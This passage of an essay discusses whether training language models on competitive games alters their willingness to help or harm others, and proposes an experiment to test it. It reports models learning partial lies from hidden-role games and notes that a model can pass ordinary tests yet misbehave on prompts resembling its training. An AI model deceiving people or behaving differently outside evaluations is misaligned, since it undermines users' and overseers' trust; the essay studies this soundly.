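Any player that puts a weight above −1 on its partner's payoff benefits from a high score. Even if training had made a kind model completely selfish or mildly spiteful, it would still have an incentive to give its partner good hints.

Other studies of games do measure social conduct. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained models on games where some players have secret roles, and found that changes in the models' social behaviour depended on the reward, but it tested them in games of the same kind. The rise in partial lies that He, Li and colleagues found outside such games is evidence of carry-over. It fits the habit account, because games of hidden identity reward misleading people without getting caught, but it concerns honesty rather than a readiness to harm.

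No study published by early December 2026 appears to have trained a model on zero-sum games and then tested whether it became more or less willing to help or harm others outside the games. Such a study would be far easier to run with models than with people. Researchers could train identical copies of one model for the same number of steps, some on zero-sum games, some on cooperative games and some on puzzles with no opponent. This would remove the self-selection that makes studies of boxers and wrestlers so hard to interpret.

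The researchers could then let each copy pay to help or harm a stranger it had never competed against. They should use some prompts that resemble the training games and some that don't, since a model can pass an ordinary test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training.
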